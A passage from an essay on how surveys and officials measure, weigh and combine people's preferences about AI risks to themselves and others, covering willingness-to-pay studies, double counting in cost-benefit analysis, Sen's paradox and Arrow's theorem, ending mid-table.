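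Respondents may also have valued the product itself, since "device" and "programme" are vague terms that could bring very different things to mind. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2021), in *Willingness to pay for private and public improvements of vulnerable road users' safety*, therefore used the same product for the private and public versions, a phone app that warns drivers of nearby cyclists and pedestrians and halves their risk of an accident. All 1,022 Swedes in the survey valued a version paid for by tax, and about a quarter of them also valued one that they would have to buy. On average, respondents would pay 10.28 kronor a month to buy the app and 12.01 kronor in tax to make it free for everyone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who care about both the safety and the money of others could produce this result, since the two concerns can cancel out,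 but so could people who care about neither. About a fifth of respondents thought that others would pay less than they would themselves. This group offered more than the rest, whereas people trying to spare others the tax would be expected to offer less.

A larger survey by the same group found that people sometimes valued the private version of a safety measure more and sometimes the public one. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, asked 2,667 people about several ways to make walking and cycling safer. To halve the risk, people would pay 18.41 kronor a month for studded shoes or tyres but 11.81 for better treatment of icy paths, and 18.82 for lights on themselves or their bicycles but 12.92 for lights along the path. For the app, they would pay more for the public version, at 10.77 kronor against 7.86. Concern for strangers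 is unlikely to explain this reversal, since the answers came from the same population.

AI surveys could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a survey asks one group about buying a filter that blocks AI-written fraud on their own phones, and another about voting for a government programme against such fraud. A preference for the filter might reflect doubts about the government. The survey should instead ask the second group about a tax that would pay for the same filter, from the same company, on every phone.

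### Consumers and citizens

Researchers can also leave the danger unchanged and vary whose interests people are asked to consider. Beeson distinguishes between people who answer as consumers considering only what happens to themselves and those who answer as consumers also considering what happens to others. A pollster could ask half a sample how long a delay for safety testing they would accept if they thought only of themselves, and ask the other half the same question but tell them to think of everyone. If the first group accepted four months on average and the second accepted nine, concern for others might explain the difference. But people may be unable to put their families out of mind on request, and those told to think of everyone may give the answer that seems decent.

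Beeson's alternative is to have people answer as citizens behind a veil of ignorance, an idea from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. People learn how a policy would affect each position in society but not which position they will occupy. Suppose an AI model would make software cheaper for 90 people in a town of 100 and expose the other ten to a 1% risk of death. A selfish person who knew she was one of the 90 would approve. Behind the veil, she has a one-in-ten chance of being among the exposed, and therefore a 0.1% risk of death, so she has to take their danger seriously for her own sake.

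The veil therefore makes selfish people answer more like altruists. This helps in choosing a fair rule, but it means their answers can't be used to tell the two groups apart. Beeson's laboratory experiments support this. Pure altruism best fitted participants' choices when they knew their positions, but self-interest and altruism fitted equally well behind the veil. In a second experiment, the way the tax was divided affected what participants would pay only when they knew their positions.

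Choices behind the veil also depend on people's attitudes to gambling. Rawls expected people to make the worst-off position as good as possible, but hardly any participants in earlier experiments did so. Most were somewhat averse to risk. A cautious answer may therefore reflect a dislike of gambling more than sympathy for whoever loses. For extinction, every position carries the same danger, so the veil hides only who would gain most from the technology and who has the most years to lose.

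### Jobs, profits and strict rules

One large survey on AI did vary who gained and who lost. Social Europe (2026) reports its results for 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea and nine European countries. It dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one passage and to 2024 and 2025 in another. Respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI in three situations where it replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well.

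Left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules than those on the right, but the situation mattered at least as much as ideology. Voters for radical-right parties responded to the situation as much as anyone else.

People were less strict about AI when profits were higher, which shows that they weigh its losses against its gains. Higher profits would have made no difference if people had considered only the workers who lost their jobs, and should have made them stricter if they had mainly resented firms that gain at workers' expense. Some may have expected the profits to reach other people through wages, taxes or pensions.

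The survey doesn't show whose gains and losses respondents had in mind. A respondent might relax when new jobs appear because laid-off strangers could find work, or because she could. The researchers didn't tell respondents whether they were among the workers affected. Social Europe suggests that people may accept looser rules where unemployment insurance is generous, which also fits both motives, since good insurance protects respondents and their neighbours. The researchers could learn more by asking about an industry in which neither the respondent nor her family works, or by comparing the answers of retired and working people.

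Other surveys have asked about the two worries separately. Dreksler and colleagues found that more people worry about AI's effect on overall employment than about its effect on their own livelihoods. Asking about both worries comes closer to measuring concern for others than asking people to forecast job losses. But mass unemployment could bring higher taxes and more crime, so even people with secure jobs have selfish reasons to fear it.

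### Dying together and dying separately

In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies gets the same score as the certain death of 97% of people, which suggests a cleaner comparison. In a world of eight billion, both mean 7.76 billion expected deaths. If a lottery picked the victims in the second case, each person's chance of dying would also be 97% either way.

Yet the outcomes are very different. In the first case there is a 3% chance that nobody dies and a 97% chance that humanity ends. In the second, 240 million people survive for certain, and they could have children, rebuild cities and keep languages and sciences alive. Someone who cares about humanity's future has a strong reason to prefer the second. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes may prefer the first, in which everyone shares the same fate. Others may feel that a launch certain to kill billions is murder in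 a way that a gamble is not.

The same contrast works with a 1% risk. If each person faced a separate 1% risk, almost exactly 80 million people would die. If everyone shared a single 1% risk, the expected number of deaths would also be 80 million, but there would be a 99% chance that nobody would die and a 1% chance that everyone would. A respondent's own risk is the same in both cases, so its size can't explain a strong preference between them.

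She might still have a selfish reason. Suppose she has 100 relatives and friends. If the risks are separate, the chance that all of them survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so even if she lives, she will probably lose at least one of them. If everyone dies together, she won't be left to grieve. A survey should therefore ask people what they were thinking of, or add a version in which the separate deaths don't include their relatives or friends.

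### A survey that varies the danger

A fuller survey could use several versions of a description of an AI system that would deliver a treatment adding five years of healthy life, at some risk. Each randomly chosen group would read one version and say whether the developer should be allowed to release the system.

| Version | Who is in danger | What might happen | Who gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
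| A | The respondent | A 1% chance that she dies | The respondent |
| B | Everyone | Each person separately has a 1% chance of dying | Everyone |
| C | Everyone | A 1% chance that all die together | Everyone |
| D | Ten relatives and friends | Each separately has a 1% chance of dying | The same ten |
| E | Ten strangers | Each separately has a 1% chance of dying | The same ten |
| F | Ten strangers | Each separately has a 1% chance of dying | Ten other strangers |
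| G | Nobody now alive | A 1% chance that no more children are ever born | Everyone |

Version A comes closest to measuring concern for oneself, although a parent may refuse because her children need her. Version B keeps the respondent's own risk and benefit the same and adds everyone else's. If support is lower for B than for A, some people are probably giving others' deaths more weight than others' gains. Similar support for A and B would not prove that people are selfish, because a pure altruist would approve of both if she were willing to take the gamble herself and assumed that others were too.

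Respondents have nothing personal at stake in E, so a refusal has to come from concern for strangers or from a principle about endangering them. Comparing D with E shows how much closeness matters. E and F involve the same danger and differ only in who benefits, so comparing them isolates the objection to making some people bear a risk for the good of others. Researchers could also tell half of the E group that the ten strangers had agreed to the risk. If support were much higher in that half, lack of consent would be a large part of the objection.

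Comparing B with C tests whether people mind a shared catastrophe more than the same expected number of separate deaths. Nobody dies early in version G, so people who refuse G but accept A probably care about future generations or about humanity's survival. Another version, in which humanity survives but with far fewer people, could separate those two motives.

To reliably detect a difference between 50% and 55% support, a survey like this would need about 1,600 people for each version, or roughly 11,000 in all. That is fewer than the 14,239 in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on regulatory designs. Asking each person about several versions would cost less, but people who had just approved a danger to strangers might feel obliged to approve the same danger to themselves.

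Neither the 11-country survey nor the main American polls of 2026 made these comparisons. Some less well-known survey on AI may have done so.

### When one's own good depends on others

Better survey design can't remove every difficulty. To measure how much a person values her own survival, a researcher might offer her a shelter that would save only her from an AI catastrophe. She might value her life and still refuse to pay anything for the shelter, because she doesn't want to live alone on an empty planet.

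Suppose she rates four outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Everyone else survives | Everyone else dies |
|---|---|---|
| She survives | 100 | 10 |
| She dies | 30 | 0 |

Suppose a survey respondent values preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including her, at 100 points. A researcher can divide those points in two ways. If the researcher counts the respondent's death first, it accounts for 70 points, and everyone else's deaths account for the other 30. If the researcher counts everyone else's deaths first, they account for 90 points, and hers accounts for only 10. Her concern for herself therefore makes up either 70% or 10% of the total. The order matters because much of the value of her life depends on other people being in it. Both calculations are correct, and more data wouldn't settle which one to use.

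Version G has the same problem. A selfish person of 30 might dread a world without children because nobody would be left to grow her food or nurse her at 80. A scientist might feel that her work on a cure had lost its point if there would be no future patients. It isn't clear whether she would be disappointed for herself or for them.

Concern for others is easier to measure separately from concern for oneself when the harm is smaller. If criminals used an AI model to shut down one hospital in a distant country, a survey respondent's life would go on much as before, so the survey could measure her concern for the patients with little interference from her concern for herself.

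## Should preferences about other people's risks count?

Even if researchers could measure exactly how much people in Ohio care about patients in a distant hospital, officials would still have to decide whether to count that concern. A careful official will already have counted the patients' lives when setting the limit on risk. Adding the Ohioans' concern might complete the calculation, or it might count the same lives twice.

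### Popularity and prejudice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to leave out other-regarding preferences like the Ohioans', which he called external preferences. *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Posner and Sunstein, 2017) quotes his example of a city that can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose 40 of its 100 residents swim and want the pool, 45 want to use the theatre, and 15 would use neither but admire athletes. The pool wins by 55 votes to 45, although more people would use the theatre. Dworkin objected that each swimmer benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own, so the theatregoers lose because fewer people admire them.

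The objection is more serious when people dislike those at risk. A voter might want a developer to test a dangerous model in a region whose inhabitants he despises. If officials counted that preference, the inhabitants would get less protection because other people thought less of them. For Dworkin, this defeats the purpose of counting preferences, which is to treat everyone as an equal.

American officials faced a version of the problem when they wrote a 2012 rule against rape in prisons. They relied partly on a survey in which members of the public valued preventing one rape at about $310,000. The participants had been thinking of victims outside prison. The Justice Department considered the objection that people might care less about prisoners, but refused to lower the figure. Posner and Sunstein don't say whether the department was right, but they point out that an agency that relies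 on public sympathy needs a reason to ignore the limits of that sympathy. Dworkin's principle provides a reason, but it would also rule out using the public's $310,000 figure at all.

John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, which would ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice and keep the friendly ones. He argued that we give weight to other people's wishes out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. His rule would count the votes of the athletes' admirers but not that of the hostile voter. Officials would find the rule hard to apply because they see people's answers, not their motives. A wish to delay a frontier model may come from fear for strangers or from resentment of the billionaires who would profit from it.

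Posner and Sunstein doubt that Dworkin's example involves double counting, since the admirers have preferences of their own. They are right about the arithmetic of a vote, because each of the 100 residents has one vote. But this doesn't answer the complaint about popularity. Bostrom notes that very old people may have outlived many of their friends and that very young people have had little time to make any. If an official added up everyone's concern for everyone else, a lonely widower's safety would count for less than a film star's.

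### Sen's liberal paradox

Another problem with counting every preference is that a society can't always respect both unanimous wishes and each person's right to decide a private matter, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970.

Suppose Ann and Ben have one dose of an experimental drug that an AI system designed. Ann thinks it is dangerous. She would prefer that nobody take it, but if someone must, she would rather take the risk herself than let Ben take it. Ben trusts the drug. He would most like Ann to take it, because she is more ill. His second choice is to take it himself, and his last is to throw it away.

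Ann has the right to refuse the drug, so throwing it away ranks above Ann taking it. Ben has the right to take a drug that nobody else is using, so Ben taking it ranks above throwing it away. But both of them would rather Ann took it than Ben, so Ann taking it ranks above Ben taking it. Whichever outcome an official picks, one of these principles ranks another outcome above it.

The paradox disappears if the official considers only what each person wants for themselves. Ann doesn't want the drug and Ben does, so Ben takes it. Their concern for each other creates the conflict, even though it is entirely kind. Ann could agree to take the drug if Ben promised not to, and both would prefer that to Ben taking it. But if only Ann can give up her right to refuse, nobody else can use the preference she shares with Ben as a reason to make her take the drug.

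Sen's result supports keeping other people's preferences out of decisions that belong to one person, but not out of every decision. A developer that releases a model capable of attacking hospitals isn't making a private decision, so counting Ann's concern for the patients doesn't take away any right the developer had.

### When concern for others cancels out

Economists have encountered the double-counting problem in cost-benefit analysis, where a policy passes if its total benefits, usually valued by willingness to pay, exceed its total costs. If Peter would pay for Paul's safety, an analyst must decide whether to add that amount to what Paul would pay.

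In *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?* (1982), Theodore Bergstrom argued against adding the value people place on other people's safety. His reasoning, according to Brady's *The Value of Human Life* (2008), was that an analyst who counts Peter's pleasure that Paul is safer must also count Peter's regret that Paul has to pay for it.

Take a rule that protects two people. Each values the protection at 100 and pays 120 for it, so each loses 20, and the rule fails. Now suppose that each also cares about the other, and gives the other's whole net gain a weight of 0.3. The other's net gain is a loss of 20, so the value of the rule to each person is

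−20 + 0.3 × (−20) = −26

The rule still fails, and by more than before. But suppose that each cares only about the other's safety and not about the other's money. The value is then

100 + 0.3 × 100 − 120 = +10

and the rule passes. The table adds a person who cares only about the other's money, and shows what happens if the rule costs each of them 80.

| What each person cares about | Value if each pays 120 | Value if each pays 80 |
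|---|---|---|
| Only herself | −20 | +20 |
| Herself and the other's whole net gain | −26 | +26 |
| Herself and the other's safety | +10 | +50 |
| Herself and the other's money | −56 | −4 |

Let *v* be the value of the protection to each person, *c* the cost to each, and *a* the weight each gives to the other. Someone who cares about the other's whole net gain values the rule at (1 + *a*)(*v* − *c*). Her concern increases the size of the gain or loss, but the total is still positive only when *v* is greater than *c*. Someone who cares only about the other's safety values the rule at (1 + *a*)*v* − *c*. If *a* is 0.3 and *c* is 120, this is positive whenever *v* is more than about 92.

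In *Altruism and the value of other people's safety* (1991), Jones-Lee proved that analysts should count people's willingness to pay for others' safety in full if, and only if, that concern for others is exclusively for their safety. According to Andersson and Lindberg, he also found that the cancellation holds even if Peter judges for himself what Paul's safety and money are worth, rather than respecting Paul's priorities, as long as Peter cares about both. If people mainly care about one another's wealth, the effect is reversed and standard methods put too high a value on saving a life, as Long notes in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*.

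Real people probably fall somewhere in between, and Jones-Lee extended the analysis to such mixtures in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (1992). Brady reports Jones-Lee's estimate that allowing for altruism would raise the value of preventing a death by 10 to 40%. The US Environmental Protection Agency was then using $6.1 million, so the adjusted figure would have been $6.7 million to $8.5 million. That would reverse some decisions about safety rules whose costs slightly exceeded their benefits.

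Brady argues that people's concern is mostly for safety. He points out that in 2002, less than 10% of American welfare aid to families came as cash, and most of the rest paid for things like medical care, food and housing. But taxpayers may prefer to give food because they don't trust poor people with money, and farmers and hospitals have their own reasons to lobby for aid in that form, so the welfare budget is weak evidence of what people would want for strangers they trust.

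### The bill that nobody counts

Concern for safety alone changes the result because each person counts what the other gains and ignores what the other pays. The protection is worth 200 to the pair, and their concern for each other's safety adds 60, bringing the total above the cost of 240. If they gave equal weight to what the other pays, the costs would rise by 72 to 312 and exceed the benefits again.

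This looks like a reason to distrust the +10. Neither person thinks the protection is worth 120 for herself. The rule passes only because each wants the other to be safer than the other would choose to be, like two friends who give each other expensive burglar alarms that neither would have bought. Yet if both understand the rule and still want it, an official who blocks it overrules everyone it affects. The case of Ann and Ben raised the same problem, since their unanimous preference also came from what each wanted for the other.

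An official could find out more by telling Peter and Paul what the rule would cost each of them. If Peter drops his support when he learns that Paul will have to cancel a holiday to pay for the rule, he had forgotten about the cost, and his earlier answer shouldn't count. If he still supports it, he may believe that Paul underestimates the danger, and the best remedy for that is to inform Paul. Suppose that each would value the protection at 130 if he knew the facts. The rule would then be worth 10 more to each of them than it costs him, so it would pass without the official needing to count their concern for each other.

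Delays to frontier AI can also lead to deaths. A woman who supports six more months of tests purely for other people's safety therefore has reason to count the patients waiting for new medicines as well as the possible victims of a cyberattack. If she counts both groups, her concern for others gives her reason to support whichever option she expects to save more lives, which may not be more testing.

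### Grandparents, grandchildren and people not yet born

Bostrom makes a similar cancellation argument in his analysis of when to launch superintelligence. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might accept a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, who would lose less by waiting. But her grandchildren might accept an earlier launch for her sake, so Bostrom concludes that concern for relatives is "roughly a wash".

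Bostrom's formula gave launch thresholds of 66% for someone with ten years to live and 23% for someone with 60, with a midpoint of 44.5%. If each moved a quarter of the way towards the other, they would choose about 55% and 34%, and the midpoint would not change. But if the older person moved halfway and the younger only a quarter, the midpoint would fall to about 39%. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the old and the young caring about each other about equally. He offers no data on this, and parents may be more willing to make sacrifices for their children than their children are for them.

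He allows one small departure from balance. If officials give extra weight to the worst off, and old people count as worse off because they have less time left, then the people they care about also get some extra weight. Most of those people are younger, so this would delay the launch slightly.

Häggström replies that he also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's analysis leaves out. Nothing can balance this concern, since people who don't yet exist can't care about anyone in return. Häggström describes Bostrom's argument a little loosely, as if it required each person to be loved by those he loves, when it requires only a balance between age groups, but his reply doesn't depend on this difference.

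Bostrom could answer that he is measuring what a launch would do for people now alive, not what they want for others. But when he discusses grandparents, he counts the welfare of those they strongly care about as part of their own interests. Häggström, who is also alive, may care as strongly about humanity's descendants as a grandmother does about a child. It isn't clear why an analysis of existing people should include her concern but not his.

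Counting people's concern about risks to others would usually lower the acceptable risk of extinction, but it may not always favour delay. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could protect civilisation from other dangers, such as new biological weapons, and someone who cared mainly about distant descendants might want that protection soon.

### Moral commitments as real preferences

Posner and Sunstein argue that officials should include people's moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis. They imagine a man called John who cares about dolphins as well as his own health and comfort, and who suffers when dolphins suffer. His loss is as real as the loss from a headache, so an official who values it at zero has made a mistake about John. They say the best available measure of that loss is how much he would pay to protect dolphins.

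American agencies have sometimes counted such commitments. When the Justice Department wrote rules on access to toilets for people who use wheelchairs, it calculated that the benefits of each requirement would match the costs if the average American valued it at between two and seven cents a year. In 1989 a federal court struck down a rule on compensation for pollution, partly because the rule gave too little weight to people who value a wilderness they never expect to visit.

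An official could use the same method for a frontier AI rule. Suppose that compulsory tests would cost Americans $500 million a year, save them $400 million in damage from cyberattacks, and also protect hospitals abroad. If the law requires her to consider only Americans, the costs exceed the benefits by $100 million. But if each of about 340 million Americans would pay 30 cents a year to protect the foreign patients, that adds $102 million, and the benefits exceed the costs by $2 million. Posner and Sunstein recommend counting foreigners and future generations in this indirect way whenever officials don't count them directly.

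The double-counting objection has little force here, because officials haven't otherwise counted the foreign patients. The objection applies if officials count the patients' lives directly. Posner and Sunstein would still add the Americans' concern, and they accept in a note that officials would then also have to add foreigners' concern for Americans. They don't address Bergstrom's result. If Americans care about both the patients' safety and the bills that other Americans pay, an official who counts only the concern for safety will approve too many rules.

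The case for counting relatives' grief is stronger. American agencies value preventing a death at about $9 million, based on evidence that people would pay around $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk to their own lives. That figure omits what parents would pay to protect a child. If a mother would pay $150 to remove the same risk to her daughter, the daughter's death would also do the mother great harm, which the $9 million leaves out. Her grief is a harm to her even if it is called an external preference. A small child also has no money of her own, so the mother isn't ignoring a payment the child would have to make for the protection. An attack on one hospital can cause this kind of harm to thousands of people who were never its patients.

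Posner and Sunstein, though, would count a commitment only if its holder suffers when others violate it, which has odd results. If someone gives to a hospital charity on principle but isn't upset when the hospital closes, their commitment would count for nothing. The concern of people who never hear about a disaster would also count for nothing. If a developer successfully hid the deaths that its model caused abroad, nobody at home would be upset, so the loss at home would be zero on this measure.

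They agree that the distress of onlookers isn't the main reason to prevent harm. If 1,000 people would each pay $1,000 to save some dolphins, their concern is worth $1 million. If those people disappeared, that value would fall to zero, but the dolphins would suffer just as much.

### Stopping a danger and stopping a choice

Much of the worry about external preferences is about meddling. Posner and Sunstein list other people's drinking, contraception and same-sex marriages among the things that people would pay to prevent. A government that added up this disapproval could ban almost anything. The liberal tradition that goes back to John Stuart Mill avoids this because it allows the state to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and does not count the disapproval itself as a harm.

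A wish to stop one person from endangering another passes that test. If Carla wants to prevent a developer from releasing a model that could shut down Dev's hospital, she wants to protect Dev from the developer, as he presumably does too, rather than tell him how to live.

Leaving out preferences like Carla's can hurt the minorities Dworkin wanted to protect. Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on an AI system for its hospital. The system would shorten everyone's wait but make dangerous mistakes with the 60 residents who have kidney disease. If everyone votes only in their own interest, the system wins by 940 to 60. If 500 of the healthy residents vote to protect their neighbours, it loses by 560 to 440. Dworkin could reply that the patients should have a right to safety whatever the vote, rather than depend on their neighbours' kindness. But where they have no such right, ignoring their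 neighbours' concern for them leaves them worse off.

The case looks different when people want to deny others a risky benefit that those others chose. Imagine 10,000 villagers who live far from any doctor. An AI clinic would prevent about 20 deaths among them each year and cause one through a wrong diagnosis. The villagers know this, want the clinic, and would pay €20 each for it, or €200,000 in all. A million people abroad dislike the idea of machines treating the sick, and each would pay €1 to stop it. If an official decides by adding up the money, the objectors win by €1 million to €200,000, and about 19 more villagers die each year than would have with the clinic.

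Some of the objectors may sincerely care about the villagers, but they attend to only one part of the villagers' welfare. The same kind of selective concern made the failing rule pass. The objectors notice the death the clinic causes and overlook both the 20 deaths it prevents and the villagers' own decision.

To tell Carla's preference from that of the clinic's opponents, an official could ask whether each would still object if the people in danger understood the risk and wanted to take it. Carla would probably stop objecting if Dev and the other patients had all agreed. The clinic's opponents already know that the villagers agree, and they object anyway. They want control over how the villagers live, and Dworkin, Mill and Sen all give good reasons to exclude that kind of preference.

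The objectors would have a case if the example changed in either of two ways. If the clinic's mistakes could spread a dangerous infection to the next village, the people there would be at risk without having agreed to it. If the company had concealed the error rate, the official could infer little about what the villagers wanted from their choice, but she should then give them the figures before she considers closing the clinic.

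Superintelligence resembles the clinic with the infection, because a man with an incurable disease can't gamble on it for a cure without endangering everyone else. People who object on behalf of others who have refused the risk aren't meddling in his life, even though their objection may keep him from getting the cure, but someone who objects only because she dislikes the thought of other people living for 1,000 years is meddling. A vote against the launch could express both objections, which is one reason the weight of such preferences depends on how officials use them.

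### Votes, amounts of money and reasons

Voting doesn't count anyone twice, because each person has one ballot, whether she uses it for herself, her children or strangers. Officials couldn't remove external preferences anyway, since ballots don't record motives. Dworkin could still object that popular groups do better than unpopular ones. His remedy was to give individuals rights that a majority can't override, particularly on questions where prejudice is likely to decide the result. For frontier AI, this might mean a maximum risk that developers may impose on any group, however unpopular. Voters could then set a stricter limit out of concern for others, but they couldn't raise the maximum out of hostility.

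Double counting does the most damage when officials convert preferences into money, because sums of money add up without limit. Officials count Paul's safety once when they add what he would pay for it, and again for each friend who would pay something to protect him, but they usually don't record his friends' regret about what it costs him. Converting preferences into money also gives rich people's concerns more weight than poor people's. A billionaire who would pay €1 million to protect his favourite city counts for as much as 100,000 people who would each pay €10 to protect theirs.

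The amounts people say they would pay are also doubtful when they consider one cause at a time. Posner and Sunstein suppose that a survey finds the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, or more than $1 billion in total. If surveys on 1,000 other good causes each found the same, the average American would appear willing to pay $5,000 a year, even though the median household income was about $56,000 at the time and all charitable donations came to about 2% of national income. Someone asked what she would pay to protect foreign hospitals from AI might sincerely offer $5, then almost nothing after seeing the other causes.

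An official who measures costs and benefits in money should therefore leave out people's concern for others whose own safety is already counted, unless she has good evidence that the concern goes beyond what those others want for themselves and a reason to count it. She can include concern for people whom the law prevents her from counting directly. She should also include grief and other losses to the person who cares.

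A preference treated as a reason doesn't become stronger when more people repeat it. If releasing a model would endanger patients abroad, that is a reason for caution whether one person points it out or a million do. An official can weigh the danger once, regardless of how many supporters the patients have. She can also examine the reason, which she can't do with a ballot or a sum of money. Learning that the tests didn't cover hospitals with old software may change her decision, while the objection that machines shouldn't treat the sick gives her little to weigh against the villagers' wishes.

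A drawback of using preferences only as reasons is that officials can hear a good reason and dismiss it. A million votes are much harder to ignore than a million letters. The number of letters is still somewhat informative, since it may show that people won't accept a rule or that officials have overlooked a harm that is obvious to everybody else. But if 10,000 people write to say that a risk estimate left out the patients of a foreign hospital, officials should add those patients to the estimate once, not 10,000 times.

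## Combining many people's preferences into one rule

After officials decide which preferences to count, they still have to combine them into one rule, and the method they choose can decide the outcome. For example, five people might state the highest yearly probability of an AI catastrophe they would tolerate in exchange for the technology's benefits as 0, 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

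| Method | Limit | People who would tolerate that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0 | 5 |
| Four-fifths majority | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 |
| Median (the middle answer) | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Mean | About 2.2%, or 1 in 45 | 1 |

Requiring unanimity lets the most cautious person set the limit, which makes sense only if no benefit to the others could justify a risk she refuses. The median gives everyone equal weight but ignores how far apart the answers are. If the fifth person had said 1 in 2 rather than 1 in 10, the median would still be 1 in 10,000.

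The mean depends on the absolute distances between the answers. It gives the gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 about 900 times as much weight as the gap between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, although the first is a tenfold difference and the second a hundredfold one. One high answer therefore outweighs four low ones, and the limit ends up at a level that four of the five people reject.

Using the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the fifth person claims she would tolerate 49%, the mean rises to the 10% she really wants. She can't move the median by exaggerating, because her answer is already above it. For this reason, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests median-based procedures for setting numerical thresholds.

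Officials who want a more cautious limit can keep this protection by adding fixed "phantom" votes, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. With two phantom votes for zero, the middle of the seven answers is 1 in 1,000,000. But whoever chooses the phantom votes is making a judgement about acceptable risk.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Many decisions about frontier AI are choices between policies rather than numbers. For example, three groups of equal size might rank a pause in development, mandatory licensing of developers and voluntary standards.

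| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Pause | Licensing | Voluntary standards |
| Group 2 | Licensing | Voluntary standards | Pause |
| Group 3 | Voluntary standards | Pause | Licensing |

Each ranking is reasonable. Group 1 wants as much protection as possible. Group 2 wants oversight but fears that a pause would let other countries get ahead. Group 3 dislikes regulation but prefers a temporary pause to a permanent licensing agency.

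Two of the three groups prefer the pause to licensing, two prefer licensing to voluntary standards, and two prefer voluntary standards to the pause. Whichever option the legislature adopts, two-thirds of the people would prefer another.

The order of voting then decides the result. If the legislature first votes between the pause and licensing, the pause wins and then loses to voluntary standards. If it first votes between licensing and voluntary standards, licensing wins and then loses to the pause. The option introduced last wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three outcomes by setting the order of the votes.

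A legislature can stop the chair from doing this by fixing the order in advance, perhaps by requiring that the existing arrangement always enter the voting last. But a fixed order also favours somebody. In a country that already relies on voluntary standards, this rule would keep them in place, even though two-thirds of the people prefer licensing.

### Arrow's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends far beyond majority voting. He considered every possible method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked which ones met five conditions:

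- The method works whatever rankings people hold, provided that each person's ranking is coherent.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

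Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions. Every institution therefore fails to meet at least one, and officials can choose which. Majority voting, for example, does not rule out cycles.

The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, avoids cycles but lets a third option affect the choice between two others. Suppose three of five legislators rank the pause first, licensing second and voluntary standards last, while the other two rank licensing first, voluntary standards second and the pause last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, licensing wins with 7 points to 6 for the pause and 2 for voluntary standards. Yet three of the five prefer the pause to licensing, so the pause would win if voluntary standards were not on the ballot. A supporter of licensing thus has a reason to propose voluntary standards even if nobody wants them. The three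 who favour the pause can respond by pretending to like licensing least, and the pause then wins with 6 points to 5 for voluntary standards and 4 for licensing.

A committee might instead treat options as tied when its members disagree about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must still be consistent and Arrow's other conditions hold, there must be a group of members who each have a veto. A stakeholder panel that acts only by consensus is one example. Its preferences never form a cycle, but a single developer or campaign group can keep the present rules in force indefinitely.

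When majority preferences form a cycle, the public has no single favourite among the options, but elections can still remove officials who ignore everybody. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Arrow's first condition is also very demanding, since it requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, including many that may never occur.

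### Do AI rules lie on one scale?

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found that majority voting works well in a common situation. The options lie along a scale, such as a limit on risk that runs from strict to loose. Each voter has a favourite point and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every alternative.

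The three groups above don't fit this pattern, because Group 3 prefers both extremes to licensing. As Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, no ordering of the options makes all three rankings fit. Each option is some group's last choice, so whichever option is in the middle, the group that ranks it last will prefer both extremes.

American opinion in 2026 looked more orderly. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, mandatory standards beat both a ban and no regulation, as Black's result would predict for the middle option on a scale of strictness. Only 8% of voters preferred no regulation to standards, a preference that anyone who ranked standards last must have held. People like those in Group 3 were therefore rare, even allowing for the 14% who weren't sure. But the institute chose the options, and a fourth, such as licensing by an international agency, might not have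 fitted on the same scale.

Real rules differ in more than how strict they are. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people's answers also depended on how an AI system would be used. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and companies as regulators of AI in the workplace, but they preferred governments for policing and warfare. Left-right ideology didn't shape people's choices between regulatory designs, so the usual political scale is little help in combining their preferences.

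A legislature can deal with several dimensions by holding a separate vote on each. That prevents cycles when each vote is between two options, but it can produce a package that nobody wants. For example, a legislature might vote on three safeguards: testing before release, a staged release and an outside audit. Each of three equal groups wants a different pair and believes that all three together would be so expensive that developers would leave the country. Every safeguard passes with two-thirds of the vote, so the legislature adopts all three, which everybody considers the worst package. A final vote on the whole package would reject it, but could also bring back the cycles.

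Deliberation can also help. The political scientists David Miller and John Dryzek and the philosopher Christian List have argued that it can lead people to see a question in similar terms, and List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that it sometimes does. People only have to agree on what they disagree about, such as how strict a rule should be. But deliberation takes time, and a facilitator who describes the question as one of strictness may push aside people who care more about who enforces the rule.

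### Three panellists and a dangerous model

Groups also have trouble combining judgements about facts. For example, a panel might have to block a model's release if and only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Block the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | Yes | No | No |
| Panellist B | No | Yes | No |
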